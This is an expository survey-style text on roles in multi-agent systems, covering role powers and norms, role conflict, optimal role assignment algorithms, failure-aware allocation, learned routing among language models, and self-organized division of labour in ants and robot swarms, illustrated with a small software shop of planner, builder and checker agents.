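A role can also give its holder something. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* expresses this with two sets of capabilities:

c(a, w) ⊆ cr(a, r, w)

When agent a plays role r in situation w, it can still do everything it can do there by itself, and it may be able to do more. A gatekeeper has to distinguish what an agent can do by itself from what it can do in the role. If the checker's role comes with access to the approval log, the gatekeeper would be wrong to reject the builder for that role because it cannot open the log by itself.

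In some systems, taking up a role adds code to the agent. Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi (2005), in *Injecting roles in Java agents through runtime bytecode manipulation*, present RoleX, which does this for agents written in Java. An agent picks a role from a repository and requests it. RoleX stops the agent, inserts the role's code into the agent's own code and restarts it. If the insertion fails, the agent normally resumes with an error message. The agent's programmer cannot know the new functions' names in advance, so each function comes with a description of what it does, and a built-in translator finds the function that matches a given description. The agent loses these functions when it releases the role. An agent that books a flight and then a hotel room can therefore take on one booking role after the other, without carrying the code for both from the start.

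Approving a change is a different sort of addition, because every agent in the shop can already write "approved" under a change. The checker's role gives the word an effect. Boella and van der Torre explain such powers with a formula from the philosopher John Searle, "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a department director's signature on an order, unlike a visitor's, counts as the department's commitment to pay for the goods.

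Boella and van der Torre distinguish three kinds of power, and the checker could have all of them. It can act for the institution, as when its approval releases a change on the shop's behalf. It can alter its own role by taking on new responsibilities, for example by promising a same-day answer on an urgent change. And it can affect other roles, because sending a change back obliges the builder to repair it.

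An agent that acts without permission breaks a norm, but if it lacks the power to perform the act, its attempt has no effect. *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) gives the example of an auction, where an agent that doesn't follow the rules for making a bid has not made one. The shop can regiment its ban on self-approval by withholding the power, so that a builder that tries to approve its own change only leaves a comment. If the shop relies on sanctions instead, the builder has the power to approve its own change but not the permission. RoleX makes powers easy to withhold because other programs can see which roles an agent has. For example, a flight database can refuse any reservation request that does not come from the flight administrator.

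### When duties change during the run

An agent's duties can also change while it stays in the same role. Derakhshan and colleagues propose a method for this, with an auction as their main example. Before the run, the designer defines a few broad roles (seller, buyer and auctioneer) and writes conditional norms for them. When an agent joins, its first action determines its role. From then on, a norm can come into force when agents enter or leave, when somebody acts or another event occurs, when a quantity such as the price changes, or when an important time arrives.

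For example, suppose a buyer bids less than the current highest bid. The software records this as a fact, and a rule engine searches the store for norms whose conditions now hold. It finds that the auctioneer must reject the bid, and the software displays this duty to the auctioneer. Once the auctioneer rejects the bid, the software removes the duty. If the auctioneer lets the bid stand, another norm prescribes a punishment. When the auction closes, the buyer with the highest bid acquires a duty to pay, although it was already a buyer.

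The designer could also have created a separate role for the successful bidder, with a duty to pay that always applies. Or every member of the auction house could have that duty, but only once they have made the highest bid, the auctioneer has accepted it, and the auction has closed. Agents with narrow roles have simple duties but change roles often, while those with broad roles seldom change roles but have to work out which of their many duties apply. Derakhshan and colleagues say that many narrow roles take designers longer to prepare, while a single broad role gives each agent a large and possibly conflicting set of duties, which slows its decisions. They leave open which applications suit each choice.

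The roles are still not endogenous, because the designer has written every norm in the store and the store stays fixed during the run. The agents' actions affect only when a particular agent acquires a duty.

### Role conflict and role ambiguity

Kahn and his co-workers classified role conflicts in organizations by the source of the incompatible demands. One person may make both demands, as when a shop owner wants every test run and an answer in five minutes. Two people may make them, as when a planner wants strict checks and a builder wants lenient ones. The demands may also come from two roles that the same person holds, or the role may clash with the holder's own values.

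Role ambiguity means that the holder does not know what others expect, how to meet their expectations or what will follow if it fails. A checker told to "be reasonable about small faults" may face no contradictory demands, but it can't tell what it is supposed to do.

The stand-in checker shows how two sound roles can conflict. The newcomer submits a change that fails its tests, and the builder, acting as checker, sends it back. The newcomer is busy, so the planner assigns the repair to the builder. If e stands for editing the code in this change, the agent now has two norms:

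- O_builder(e): as builder, it must edit the code
- F_checker(e): as checker, it must not edit the code

Forbidding e means obliging the agent not to do e, so an agent that is also obliged to do e cannot comply with both. Deactivating the checker's role does not help, because the prohibition holds as long as the agent has the role, even while it is acting as a builder. The agent could deact the role, repair the code, enact the role again and approve the change. It would then have approved its own repair without breaking the owner's rule, since the newcomer wrote the change. To close this gap, the owner needs a rule about the history of each change: no agent may approve a change it has edited.

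The simplest way to avoid such conflicts is to forbid combining the roles in advance. In Ward and Henderson-Sellers's scheme, a role's definition can list other roles that the same agent must not hold, and roles that must not exist anywhere in the community. For instance, nobody can become president while there is a monarch. But in a small team, a strict ban may leave no agent allowed to stand in when the checker fails.

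If the combination is unavoidable, the task can sometimes move to another agent. The agents in *Model Checking AORTA* can delegate objectives to others they depend on, and the planner in the shop could wait until the newcomer is free to make the repair. Otherwise, one norm has to take priority, and the owner should specify which. An agent that relies on its own priority order, like the player in Boella and van der Torre's example, may choose the option that puts its discount codes online soonest.

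Owners cannot foresee every conflict, however. Derakhshan and colleagues consider this a key reason for letting agents violate norms, since an agent on the spot may be able to judge which norm matters more. Drivers in Britain must keep to the left, but when a landslip blocks the lane, it makes more sense to cross to the right than to hit it or wait for somebody to clear it. Similarly, the shop could let the agent repair the change, record the breach and have the owner check that change personally. This is sensible if such cases are rare, but if they come up every day, the owner has taken on the checker's role.

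Priorities don't help with ambiguity, which requires better information. The software that Derakhshan and colleagues describe shows each agent its current duties and can answer questions about them. This removes doubt about which norms apply, but it doesn't explain what they mean. The checker can look up its duty to be reasonable about small faults and still not know whether a misspelt button counts as one. Either the owner has to decide, or the checker and the builders will settle it between them case by case, much as Turner thought people usually do.

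## How does a designer decide which agent gets which role?

Often several agents could take the same role, and the best candidate for one role may also be the only good candidate for another. The designer therefore has to compare whole teams. Suppose the shop's owner starts afresh with three agents, A, B and C, and scores each of them in each role from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Planner | Builder | Checker |
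|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the computer scientist Haibin Zhu's model of role-based collaboration, such a table is a qualification matrix, Q. The obvious method, which is to repeatedly pick the highest score among the remaining agents and roles, doesn't always give the highest total. Here it makes A the planner (0.9) and C the checker (0.5), which leaves B to build with a score of only 0.3, for a total of 1.7. If A builds, B plans and C checks, the total is 2.1. A is the best planner, but B plans almost as well and is a poor builder, so the team gains more from A as its builder.

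The general problem also needs the number of holders for each role, L. Let T[i, j] be 1 if agent i gets role j, and 0 otherwise. The designer then looks for the T that gives the highest total:

maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ Q[i, j] × T[i, j]

- Σᵢ T[i, j] = L[j] for every role j (each role has the right number of holders)
- Σⱼ T[i, j] ≤ 1 for every agent i (no agent has more than one role)

In the shop, L is 1 for every role. The designer can also weight the roles if some matter more than others. Here, A should plan only if planning counts more than five times as much as each of the other roles.

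### Finding the best assignment

Three agents can fill three roles in only six ways, so the owner can simply compare them all. For ten agents and ten roles there are more than 3.6 million ways, and for twenty there are over two quintillion. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best assignment without listing them. One way to picture it is as a market in which roles have prices and each agent prefers the role with the highest score minus price:

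1. All prices start at zero. A and B both prefer planning, while C is indifferent between planning and checking.
2. Two agents compete for one role, so its price rises until one of them has an equally good alternative. At a price of 0.1, A gets 0.8 from either planning or building.
3. A can now build, B plans for a gain of 0.7, and C checks for a gain of 0.5. Every agent has a role that it likes at least as much as any other, so the algorithm stops.

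The prices also prove that no better assignment exists. At these prices, the three agents can gain at most 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the prices add up to 0.1, so the scores in any assignment total at most 2.1.

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, tested the algorithm on a 700-megahertz Pentium III, where it matched 300 robots to 300 tasks in less than a second, and tens of robots in less than a millisecond. The robots can instead bid for tasks in a real auction, so that no central computer needs all the scores. An auction usually takes fewer messages but more time, and Gerkey and Matarić favour the central method for teams of up to about 200 robots.

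Many robot teams nevertheless use a greedy method, which picks the highest remaining score each time. Its total is always at least half of the best possible total, but it can be close to half. Suppose A scores 0.9 as planner and 0.89 as builder, while B scores 0.89 as planner and 0 as builder. The greedy method makes A the planner, for a total of 0.9, although the opposite assignment would give 1.78. Such cases may be rare in practice. Gerkey and Matarić report anecdotal evidence that greedy methods do very well on typical robot problems. With small teams, though, designers have little reason to accept even a small loss when the exact answer takes a millisecond to compute.

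The problem is this easy only under several assumptions. Each agent has at most one role, and its score does not depend on who fills the other roles. The designer knows all the scores, decides once, and doesn't need to plan for later. Adding up the scores also implies that an excellent planner can make up for a bad checker. An owner who disagrees could require a minimum score for the checker.

### Shared tasks and schedules

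Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems by whether a robot can do several tasks at once, whether a task can need several robots, and whether the allocation covers only the present or a longer period. They write about tasks, but these include continuing ones such as watching a building's entrance, and they treat the changing roles of robot soccer players as the same kind of problem. Relaxing the assumptions has these effects:

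| What changes | Example in the shop | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Three agents fill three roles now | Optimal assignment, which the Hungarian algorithm solves |
| The allocation covers a longer period | Three builders share twelve jobs this week | Scheduling |
| A task can need several agents | A builder and a translator must produce a page together | Set partitioning, which divides the agents into groups |
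| An agent can do several tasks at once | One agent plans and checks at the same time | Set partitioning, with agents and tasks exchanged |
| Both of these | Agents belong to several overlapping groups | Set covering, in which groups may share members |

All of these except optimal assignment are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Designers can still solve small cases exactly and larger ones approximately. Airline crew scheduling is a set partitioning problem, and Gerkey and Matarić note that approximate methods solved problems with hundreds of rows and columns within tens of seconds on mid-1990s workstations.

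Groups are difficult to handle because a group's value is not the sum of its members' scores. If a task needs a particular device, a group without it is worth nothing for that task, however capable its members are. The shop could have a similar problem even with one agent per role. If A and C run on the same language model, C may overlook the mistakes A tends to make. C's score as checker would then depend on who built the change, and Q cannot record that.

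Sometimes tasks arrive one at a time, and each must go immediately to a free robot, which cannot be reassigned later. Giving each task to the best free robot then guarantees at least a third of what a planner with perfect foresight would achieve. No other rule can guarantee more without some knowledge of future tasks.

### Designing the organization as well

Q also takes the list of roles as given. In a large system, the designer may not know how many managers the agents need, if any. *Automated organization design for multi-agent systems* (Sims, Corkill and Lesser, 2007) presents KB-ORG, a program that works this out. The paper's example is a network of radars that detect and track vehicles. Each radar covers a circle with a 20-foot radius, but only a third of it at a time, and several radars must combine their data to locate a vehicle. The agents that control the radars therefore have to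 coordinate their scans.

The user gives KB-ORG a tree of goals, the agents' capabilities, the expected traffic, the performance required and descriptions of possible roles. The program then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It chooses a role for each goal, such as radar scanner for the goal of finding new vehicles.
2. It looks for agents that can fill the role together. For scanning, at least three of them must be able to see every point in the area.
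3. If several agents share a role, it adds the goal of coordinating them and chooses roles for that, such as manager and subordinate.
4. If there are several managers, it treats them in the same way, which can add another level of management.

Changing the conditions produced four different designs:

| Conditions | Design |
|---|---|
| 36 agents, detection within 3 seconds, communication costlier than computing load | Six managers, which also verify and handle detections and coordinate as equals |
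| The same, but with load costlier than communication | Six managers, while other agents verify and handle detections |
| As in the first row, but detection within 2 seconds | Six managers under one upper-level manager |
| As in the first row, but with 100 agents in a larger area | Nine managers under two upper-level managers |

An extra level of management can speed up detection because the managers can agree on a scanning schedule in advance, and a single superior can resolve conflicts between their schedules before any vehicle arrives.

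KB-ORG took a few seconds to produce each design, and its first closely resembles one that people had made by hand for the same problem. This is encouraging, but the search is greedy and may miss better designs. KB-ORG also ranks complete designs by their estimated communication and computing load, not by how well they track vehicles. Much of its speed comes from rules of thumb that its designers supplied. *Separating Application-Specific and Organizational Coordination Issues during Multi-Agent Organizational Design and Instantiation* (Sims, Corkill and Lesser, 2004) describes an earlier version, which assumes that n agents need on the order of n² messages to coordinate as equals but only on the order of n under a manager. That version therefore has agents coordinate as equals only in very small groups.

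The designs still leave the agents considerable freedom. KB-ORG assigns long-term roles, but the agents decide where to point their radars from moment to moment, and they may depart from the design when it doesn't suit local conditions. The program also reserves some of their capacity for temporary teams, whose membership changes as a vehicle moves through the area.

### Planning for failure

An assignment with the highest total at the start can still turn out badly if an agent fails. Nair, Tambe and Marsella's *Role Allocation and Reallocation in Multiagent Teams* accounts for this with a model called the role-based multiagent team decision problem. The model contains the possible states of the world, the agents' actions, the probability of each outcome, what each agent may observe, and a reward the whole team shares. Taking a role and carrying it out are separate kinds of action. A policy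 specifies what each agent does after every possible sequence of observations, and the best policy has the highest expected reward over a fixed period.

Nair and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NEXP-complete, even if the designer has already fixed what agents do in each role and only the choice of roles remains. NEXP is a class of yes-or-no problems, such as whether any policy earns at least a given reward. A computer given the right evidence can confirm a yes answer in exponential time, which may multiply with each small increase in the problem's size. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Mathematicians have proved that no method can solve them in time limited to a fixed power of the problem's size, whereas for NP-hard problems this is only widely believed.

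The number of possible policies for choosing roles grows quickly, even in a small example. Suppose an agent chooses between two roles five times and makes one of two observations between choices. A policy must specify a role for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 histories the agent can face, so one agent has 2³¹ possible policies, or about two billion. Three agents have 2⁹³ combinations of policies, a number with 28 digits.

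Nair and colleagues avoid this search by fixing the rule for later replacements and looking only for the best starting allocation. In their main example, helicopters must carry cargo through enemy territory by one of three routes. Scouts go ahead to make a route safe, but each scout leaves one fewer helicopter to carry cargo, and a scout may be shot down without the transports noticing. There are 84 ways to divide six identical helicopters among the four roles (transport, or scout on one of the three routes).

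The program doesn't need to evaluate all of these 84 allocations in full. It groups them by the number of scouts and calculates an upper limit for each group by assuming that no helicopter fails. In one run, the group with one scout had the highest limit, 4,167, but its best allocation was worth only 1,500. This eliminated three groups whose limits were lower than 1,500. The program then found an allocation with two scouts worth 2,926, more than the limit of any remaining group, so it could stop after evaluating nine allocations in full. This best allocation sent both scouts along the same route and kept four transports.

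*Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (Nair and Tambe, 2011) compares this method with two simpler ones. With six helicopters, a method that ignored failures sent a single scout along the shortest and most dangerous route. A method that allowed for failures but assumed everyone would notice them sent two scouts along the safest route. The full model added a scout on another route in case a failure went unseen, and it got the most transports to their destination.

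They also tested the model in a simulated city with two fires, five fire engines, five ambulances and five trapped civilians, who were usually concentrated at one of the fires. Over twenty runs, the model's allocation averaged 1.54 deaths, compared with 1.98 for the method that assumed full observation and 3.52 for the rules from the group's third-place entry in a 2001 rescue competition. Three researchers who knew the simulator also chose allocations, and more civilians died under each of theirs than under the model's. When four civilians were at one fire and one at the other, all three researchers sent only one ambulance to the lone civilian, and it failed to save that person, whereas the model's allocation used two. Three people are too few to show how well experts generally do, but the case illustrates how assigning ambulances in proportion to the number of victims can go wrong.

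### Reassigning roles during the run

A designer who assigns roles from outside doesn't have to fix them for the whole run. The designer can write the rule for reassignment in advance and let events decide when it applies. In the helicopter example, STEAM, a system for coordinating teams, uses a very simple rule. An agent takes over from a failed one if the failed agent's role is critical and its own is not. The soccer team FC Portugal instead compares payoffs. Nair, Tambe and Marsella adapted its rule for failures, so that agent A replaces the failed agent B if

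Utility(B's role, A) − Utility(A's role, A) > 0

Nair and colleagues compared the two rules with a benchmark that chose the best response to every failure. STEAM's rule did almost as well as the benchmark when failures were rare or the penalty for replacement was small, and otherwise the payoff rule did better. STEAM's rule was weak at the third failure in a team with three scouts, because it always sent a replacement then, even when too little time remained to complete the mission. A designer could correct this by including the replacement penalty and the risk of further failures in the rule.

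Robot soccer teams reassign roles even when no robot has failed. Most of the players are interchangeable, so a robot that is well placed to defend can become a defender. Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso's 1999 work is an early example, one of several that Gerkey and Matarić list. In a common version, each robot calculates how useful it would be in each role and broadcasts the scores to its teammates. All the robots then run the same assignment procedure, typically about ten times a second. Many teams go through the roles in order of importance and give each one to the available robot that scores highest for it.

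The scores change constantly, so two robots may keep exchanging roles without either getting much done. One team reduced this by setting stricter conditions for exchanges, including a requirement that both robots prefer the new arrangement. The shop would need a similar safeguard, because if the builder and checker swapped whenever their scores changed slightly, they would spend much of their time reading each other's unfinished work.

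The organization itself can also change. Horling, Benyo and Lesser (1999) proposed a diagnosis program that prompts such changes when the organization's surroundings or objectives shift. In all these cases, the agents may change roles often, but they follow rules that someone else wrote.

### Where the scores come from

All of these methods depend on scores that somebody has to obtain. For robots, Gerkey and Matarić define the score as the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost, or zero if the robot cannot do the task or the cost exceeds the quality. A robot that does a job with quality 20 at cost 10 is therefore as good a choice as one with quality 15 at cost 5. Each robot estimates its own scores from its sensors or plans, and noise and changes in the surroundings make the estimates inexact, so the chosen assignment is the best only according to the available information.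 If the scores leave out something important, the results can be much worse than they look.

The best assignment in the shop's table scores 0.4 more than the next, so an error smaller than 0.4 in a single score can't change the choice. But if the owner judged A's building by one unusually good sample, and its true score is 0.3 instead of 0.8, the chosen team is worth only 1.6, less than the 1.7 the greedy method would have given. Several small errors can also add up. If each of the three scores in the best assignment is 0.07 too high, and the three scores for A as planner, B as checker and C as builder are each 0.07 too low, the owner has chosen the wrong team.

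Nair and Tambe tested errors of this kind by giving their helicopter model false probabilities. Setting the failure rate on one route up to 15% too low or 10% too high made no difference. Larger errors led to too few scouts or too many. Even with the rate off by 25%, about 2.6 transports arrived on average, compared with 2.0 for the method that ignored failures. In the rescue simulation, the model lost its advantage when it overestimated the spread of fire by 20% or more. It concentrated the engines on one fire, and as many civilians were lost as under the competition rules.

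A system can also learn the scores from results. Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony-Coord*, present a router, a program that decides which language model gets each piece of work. It first makes a shortlist, usually of three agents, based on how well their described abilities match the work, their past success and their recent reliability. From the shortlist it picks the agent with the highest value of

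estimated reward + exploration bonus

The router's estimate for each agent is based on how well the agent matches the work and on its load, speed, reputation and availability. The router gives a larger bonus in situations where it has little experience, so agents with few results still get some work. Without the bonus, an agent that did badly on its first tasks might never get to improve its score. After the agents finish, the router updates its estimates.

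Guan and colleagues tested the system on 100 medical exam questions. The router that learned got 86 right, while one that always chose the top-ranked agent got 77 with the same shortlists and the same division of questions into subtasks. Learning also helped when the type of question changed. After a run of medical questions, the learning router got 69 of the first 100 school mathematics problems right and 77 of the last 100. A copy that could no longer learn fell from 69 to 65.

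In a further test, a strong agent suddenly became unreliable. The router recovered after 69 steps, and 84% of its calls succeeded after the failure, compared with 89% before. The success rate of the copy that could no longer learn fell from 90% to 17%, while that of a fixed rule stayed at around 50%. These figures come from a replay that drew delays and failures from records of real calls. A call counted as successful if it finished properly in the required format, even if the answer was wrong.

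Guan and colleagues call the resulting division of labour emergent. On medical questions, one model supplied 71% of the chosen plans, while a newer version of it carried out 62% of the subtasks. No person decided these shares, but people chose the candidates and wrote the rules for scoring them, and the agents neither negotiate nor pick their own work. A designer's rule produces this specialization during the run, and the router has less discretion than a coordinating model that invents and assigns roles.

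The router can also learn to favor agents that give wrong answers. Part of the reward depends on whether an agent's answer agrees with the majority, since the correct answer is often unknown. If most agents give the same wrong answer, the router rewards them and sends them more work. Guan and colleagues limit this part of the reward and suggest outside checks, such as software tests or human review. The shop's owner could reward the builder for changes that pass the tests and bring no customer complaints, though complaints may take weeks to arrive. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, waiting ten tasks between updates made little difference to accuracy, but longer delays gradually reduced it.

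## How can roles form when nobody assigns them?

The learning router produced a division of labour during the run, but a central program still assigned every task. In an ant colony, some workers mostly fetch food and others mostly tend larvae, although nothing assigns them these jobs. If the foragers disappear, other workers start to forage.

Engineers who want software to work like this often use the terms "self-organization" and "emergence" interchangeably. *Self-organization in multi-agent systems* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2005) defines self-organization as a process by which a system changes its own organization while it runs, without an explicit command from outside. The paper calls this process strong if the system also has no central control inside it, and weak if it does. Termites are weakly self-organizing because the queen gives off a chemical signal that determines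 how far from her the workers build their arches. The shop's team is also weakly self-organizing, because its managing agent invents roles for the helpers. Three identical agents that divided the work among themselves would be strongly self-organizing.

A pattern is emergent if it appears in the group as a whole and nobody could have predicted it by examining the members one at a time. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues add a practical test for software, under which a function is emergent if the agents' code does not depend on any knowledge of that function. A division of labour is not emergent by this test if the builder's program contains the line "leave testing to the checker".

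De Wolf and Holvoet (2004) point out in *Emergence versus self-organisation* that emergence and self-organisation can each occur without the other. The managing agent reorganizes its team, but its plan already contains the division of labour, so nothing emerges in this narrower sense. Conversely, the temperature of a gas is emergent, since no single molecule has a temperature, but a gas at a steady temperature isn't organizing itself.

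### Thresholds and demand

The best-known explanation for the ants' division of labour is the response-threshold model, which Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) present in a simple form. Every task has a stimulus that grows while the task remains undone. Hungry larvae signal more strongly, for example, and dead ants smell worse. Each ant has a response threshold for each task, which is the level of the stimulus at which it is as likely as not to start work. If s is the stimulus, or demand, and θ is the threshold, the ant takes on the task with probability

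P = sⁿ / (sⁿ + θⁿ)

The exponent n determines how abruptly the ant responds around its threshold. With n = 2, suppose that two of the shop's agents worked this way, and that the demand for testing was the number of untested changes. Their chances of starting to test would be:

| Changes waiting | Agent with threshold 2 | Agent with threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
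| 16 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

With four changes waiting, the low-threshold agent starts with probability 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and the other with probability 16/(16 + 64) = 0.2, so the low-threshold agent does most of the testing. If the owner removes the low-threshold agent, changes pile up, and once 16 are waiting, the remaining agent starts with probability 256/(256 + 64) = 0.8. It takes over the testing without any instruction and without needing to detect that the other agent is gone, though the queue is now four times as long.

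In *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers*, demand changes from one period to the next like this:

s(t + 1) = s(t) + δ − α × (share of the group working on the task)

Here δ is the new demand in each period, and α measures how effective the work is. Demand stays level when the share of the group at work equals δ/α. If δ is 1 and α is 3, a third of the group has to be working at any time to keep demand level, whatever the thresholds are. The thresholds affect who does the work and how much demand builds up before it levels off.

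Colonies with different thresholds should therefore do the same amount of work on average. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, using 120 small colonies of clonal raider ants. Some colonies contained a single type of ant, while others contained equal numbers of two types that differed in genotype, age or body size. Cameras recorded how widely each ant moved, a sign of how much it worked outside the nest.

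The average often differed between colonies, contrary to the simple model. The model also implies that two types should behave more differently when they live together, because the more responsive ants leave less work for the others. Ulrich and colleagues found this only when they mixed ants of different body sizes. Mixing ages had no detectable effect, and mixing genotypes made the ants behave more alike. The model reproduced all three patterns once the ants could also differ in efficiency and the larvae in how much work they required. In this version, efficient ants in a mixed colony worked longer to make up for inefficient ones. Real ants may not work this way, but the result suggests that a designer who sets only the thresholds will misjudge how much each agent does.

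### How identical agents come to differ

If the shop's owner gives one agent a threshold of 2 and another a threshold of 8, that in effect makes the first agent the checker. *Evolving division of labor in a response threshold model* (2023) reports a similar objection to the early insect model, which started with two castes of ants that already had different thresholds.

To explain how specialists could arise among equals, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, let thresholds change with experience. While an ant performs a task, its threshold for that task falls, which they call learning. While it does not, the threshold rises, which they call forgetting. In their main example, all thresholds start at 500 and have to stay between 1 and 1,000. Learning lowers them by 10 per unit of time and forgetting raises them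 by 1. For two identical agents, A and B, it could go like this:

1. Demand for testing reaches 450. Each agent starts with probability 0.45. By chance, A starts and B does not.
2. A tests for five units of time. Its threshold falls to 450, while B's rises to 505.
3. The next time demand is 450, A starts with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.44. The gap is small, but A is now more likely to get further practice.
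4. Once A has tested for 40 units and B for none, their thresholds are 100 and 540, leaving aside A's breaks. At a demand of 100, A starts with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.03.
5. A's work keeps demand low, so B rarely has a reason to test, and its threshold goes on rising.

An agent can become less ready to do a task even if it still does it occasionally. If it spends a share x of its time on the task, its threshold falls on balance only if 10x is greater than 1 − x, which means x must be more than 1/11, or about 9%.

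The simulation of five agents and two tasks fits this well. Three agents ended up spending about 55% of their time on task 1 and 5% on task 2. The other two spent about 80% on task 2 and 5% on task 1. Each agent's 5% share is below the break-even point, so none could return to its neglected task unless demand for that task rose. The two tasks still received equal amounts of work, each getting 1.75 agents' worth of time (3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.05 for task 1 and 2 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.05 for task 2).

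The three agents started out no better suited to task 1 than the others, and another run could have produced different specialists. When Theraulaz and colleagues gave the agents random thresholds at the start, agents with a low threshold for a task were more likely to specialize in it, and one agent specialized in both tasks.

Specialization also depends on the rates of learning and forgetting. In simulations with 100 agents, Theraulaz and colleagues varied the forgetting rate and kept the sum of the two rates at 11. Below a forgetting rate of 0.4, every agent became a specialist in both tasks, so there was little division of labour. Between 0.4 and 2, the agents came to differ. Above 2, they forgot so quickly that no specialists formed. Whoever sets these rates therefore decides whether a division of labour can form, but not which agent does which task.

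### Robots that divide the work

Krieger and Billeter (2000), in *The call of duty*, tested fixed thresholds on real robots. Teams of up to 12 had to maintain a nest's store of energy by fetching food items. The robots used little energy while they waited in the nest and most while they carried food, so sending all of them out would have been wasteful. Each robot had a different threshold and went foraging when the store fell below it. The store remained stable with three, six and nine robots but declined steadily with 12, though it never ran out. *Ant-like task allocation and recruitment in cooperative robots* reports that groups foraged more efficiently than single robots, but that larger groups gained less, probably because the robots got in one another's way.

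In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015) did not even decide in advance how the work would be divided into tasks. Their simulated robots had to bring items from a source at the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. Climbing slowed a robot to a tenth of its speed on the flat, but an item dropped on the slope slid down by itself into a pile, called the cache. Some leafcutter ants use trees in the same way. Droppers cut leaves and let them fall, and collectors carry the leaves home.

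All four robots in a team ran the same program, which could combine simple behaviours such as heading for the source, heading for the nest, wandering, picking up and dropping. Over 2,000 generations, Ferrante and colleagues selected and varied programs according to the number of items the team brought home. They gave no credit for specializing. (Training a team of neural networks by its total score follows a similar idea.)

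In 13 of 22 evolutionary runs, most items were handled by more than one robot under the final program. The best evolved team brought home an average of 135 items in 5,000 seconds. The best hand-written team, with two robots fixed as droppers and two as collectors, brought home 144, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the other runs got stuck with programs in which each robot carried its items the whole way.

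The evolved robots switched between dropping items and collecting them. A robot on its way to the source would carry home any item it found in the cache, and would climb the slope only if it found none. So more robots climbed and dropped items when the cache was empty, and more collected as it filled. None of the programs had evolved a response-threshold mechanism. This division of labour never evolved on flat ground, where hand-written generalists also did best.

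These runs took three months on a computer cluster. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) asked whether specialists are still worthwhile with less computing time. They used a similar slope, simulated a different kind of robot and evolved small neural networks over 100 generations. But they defined the dropper and collector roles themselves and evolved a specialist for each separately, as well as a generalist that did the whole job. Pairs of generalists outperformed every pair of specialists.

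One reason is that a dropper and a collector must each find and grasp every item, whereas a generalist does so only once. A pair of specialists is also limited by its weaker member. Two evolved collectors scored equally well alone, but when paired with the same dropper, one made the best specialist pair and the other made the worst. The weaker collector apparently circled at one side of the cache and missed items elsewhere.

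The comparison is tentative because it uses only three evolutionary runs for each behaviour. It is evidence against specialists that designers define and train separately, but it provides little evidence about division of labour that forms while robots work together, because these robots were not trained together.

### How it goes wrong

Two agents can respond to the same demand. When four changes are waiting in the shop, the probability that exactly one of the two agents starts testing is 0.68, and the probability that both start is 0.16. If both start and neither can see what the other is doing, they may test the same change. A shared list where agents mark the change they are working on would prevent this, but it would require a little communication.

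There is also a 0.16 chance that neither agent starts. This is harmless as long as the queue keeps growing, because one of them will soon respond. Neglect is more serious when it produces no signal. If nobody backs up the customer records, no queue forms, and the agents find out only when they need a backup. The owner would have to create a signal, such as a counter that rises every day until somebody makes a backup. Badly chosen thresholds can also spoil the division of labour. In *Evolving division of labor in a response threshold model*, one set of thresholds meant to divide a group between two tasks produced specialists in one task and none in the other.

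Krieger and Billeter warn that agents with the same threshold can all change tasks at once. Suppose the shop's three agents all stop building when ten changes are waiting to be tested. They clear the queue, go back to building together, and soon have ten untested changes again. Agents are less likely to switch at the same time if their thresholds differ or their responses are partly random, but a high exponent removes most of the randomness. With n = 8 instead of 2, an agent with threshold 8 starts a task with probability 0.004 at a demand of 4 and 0.996 at a demand of 16.

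Each agent can also choose its role from its own experience. In *Self-organized task allocation to sequentially interdependent tasks in swarm robotics* (Brutschy, Pini and colleagues, 2012), robots decide when to switch subtasks by how long they have to wait for input from another subtask. They don't need to exchange messages or know the state of the whole system. A builder in the shop could likewise start testing if it had waited too long for test results, and the three agents would seldom reach that limit at the same moment.

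Agents that learn can have the opposite problem and change tasks too slowly. Theraulaz and colleagues simulated a colony of 100 ants and removed all 50 specialists in one task. The others began to take over only when the specialists had been away for more than 1,700 units of time. Part of the delay arose because demand rose by at most 1 per unit of time, while the remaining ants' thresholds were close to 1,000. If the specialists stayed away for more than 3,700 units, their replacements tended to keep the task after the specialists returned. The colony's division of labour therefore depended on its history as well as on current demand.

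Such lock-in causes problems for engineers whenever the work changes. *Respecializing swarms by forgetting reinforced thresholds* proposes a different way of forgetting, which can make task assignments more efficient and more stable when demand shifts. In the simulations of 100 agents, however, a high forgetting rate prevented specialization altogether.

### From habit to role

An observer can identify the specialists in all these groups, and Campbell and Wu would probably say that these specialists have implicit roles. But a role in the normative sense also requires that others expect the behaviour and react when it stops, and agents that only follow thresholds do neither. When the agent that usually tests disappears, the others respond to the growing queue as they would if the builder had submitted twice as many changes, because they have no expectations about who should have emptied it.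 Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues make a similar point about ant trails, which only someone watching the whole colony can recognise as the shortest path to food.

An experimenter could test for a role by stopping the specialist and having an outside program clear the queue instead. Threshold agents would behave as before, because demand has not changed. If the others ask the specialist why it has stopped, or refuse to help it with something else until it resumes, they expected that agent in particular to do the work.

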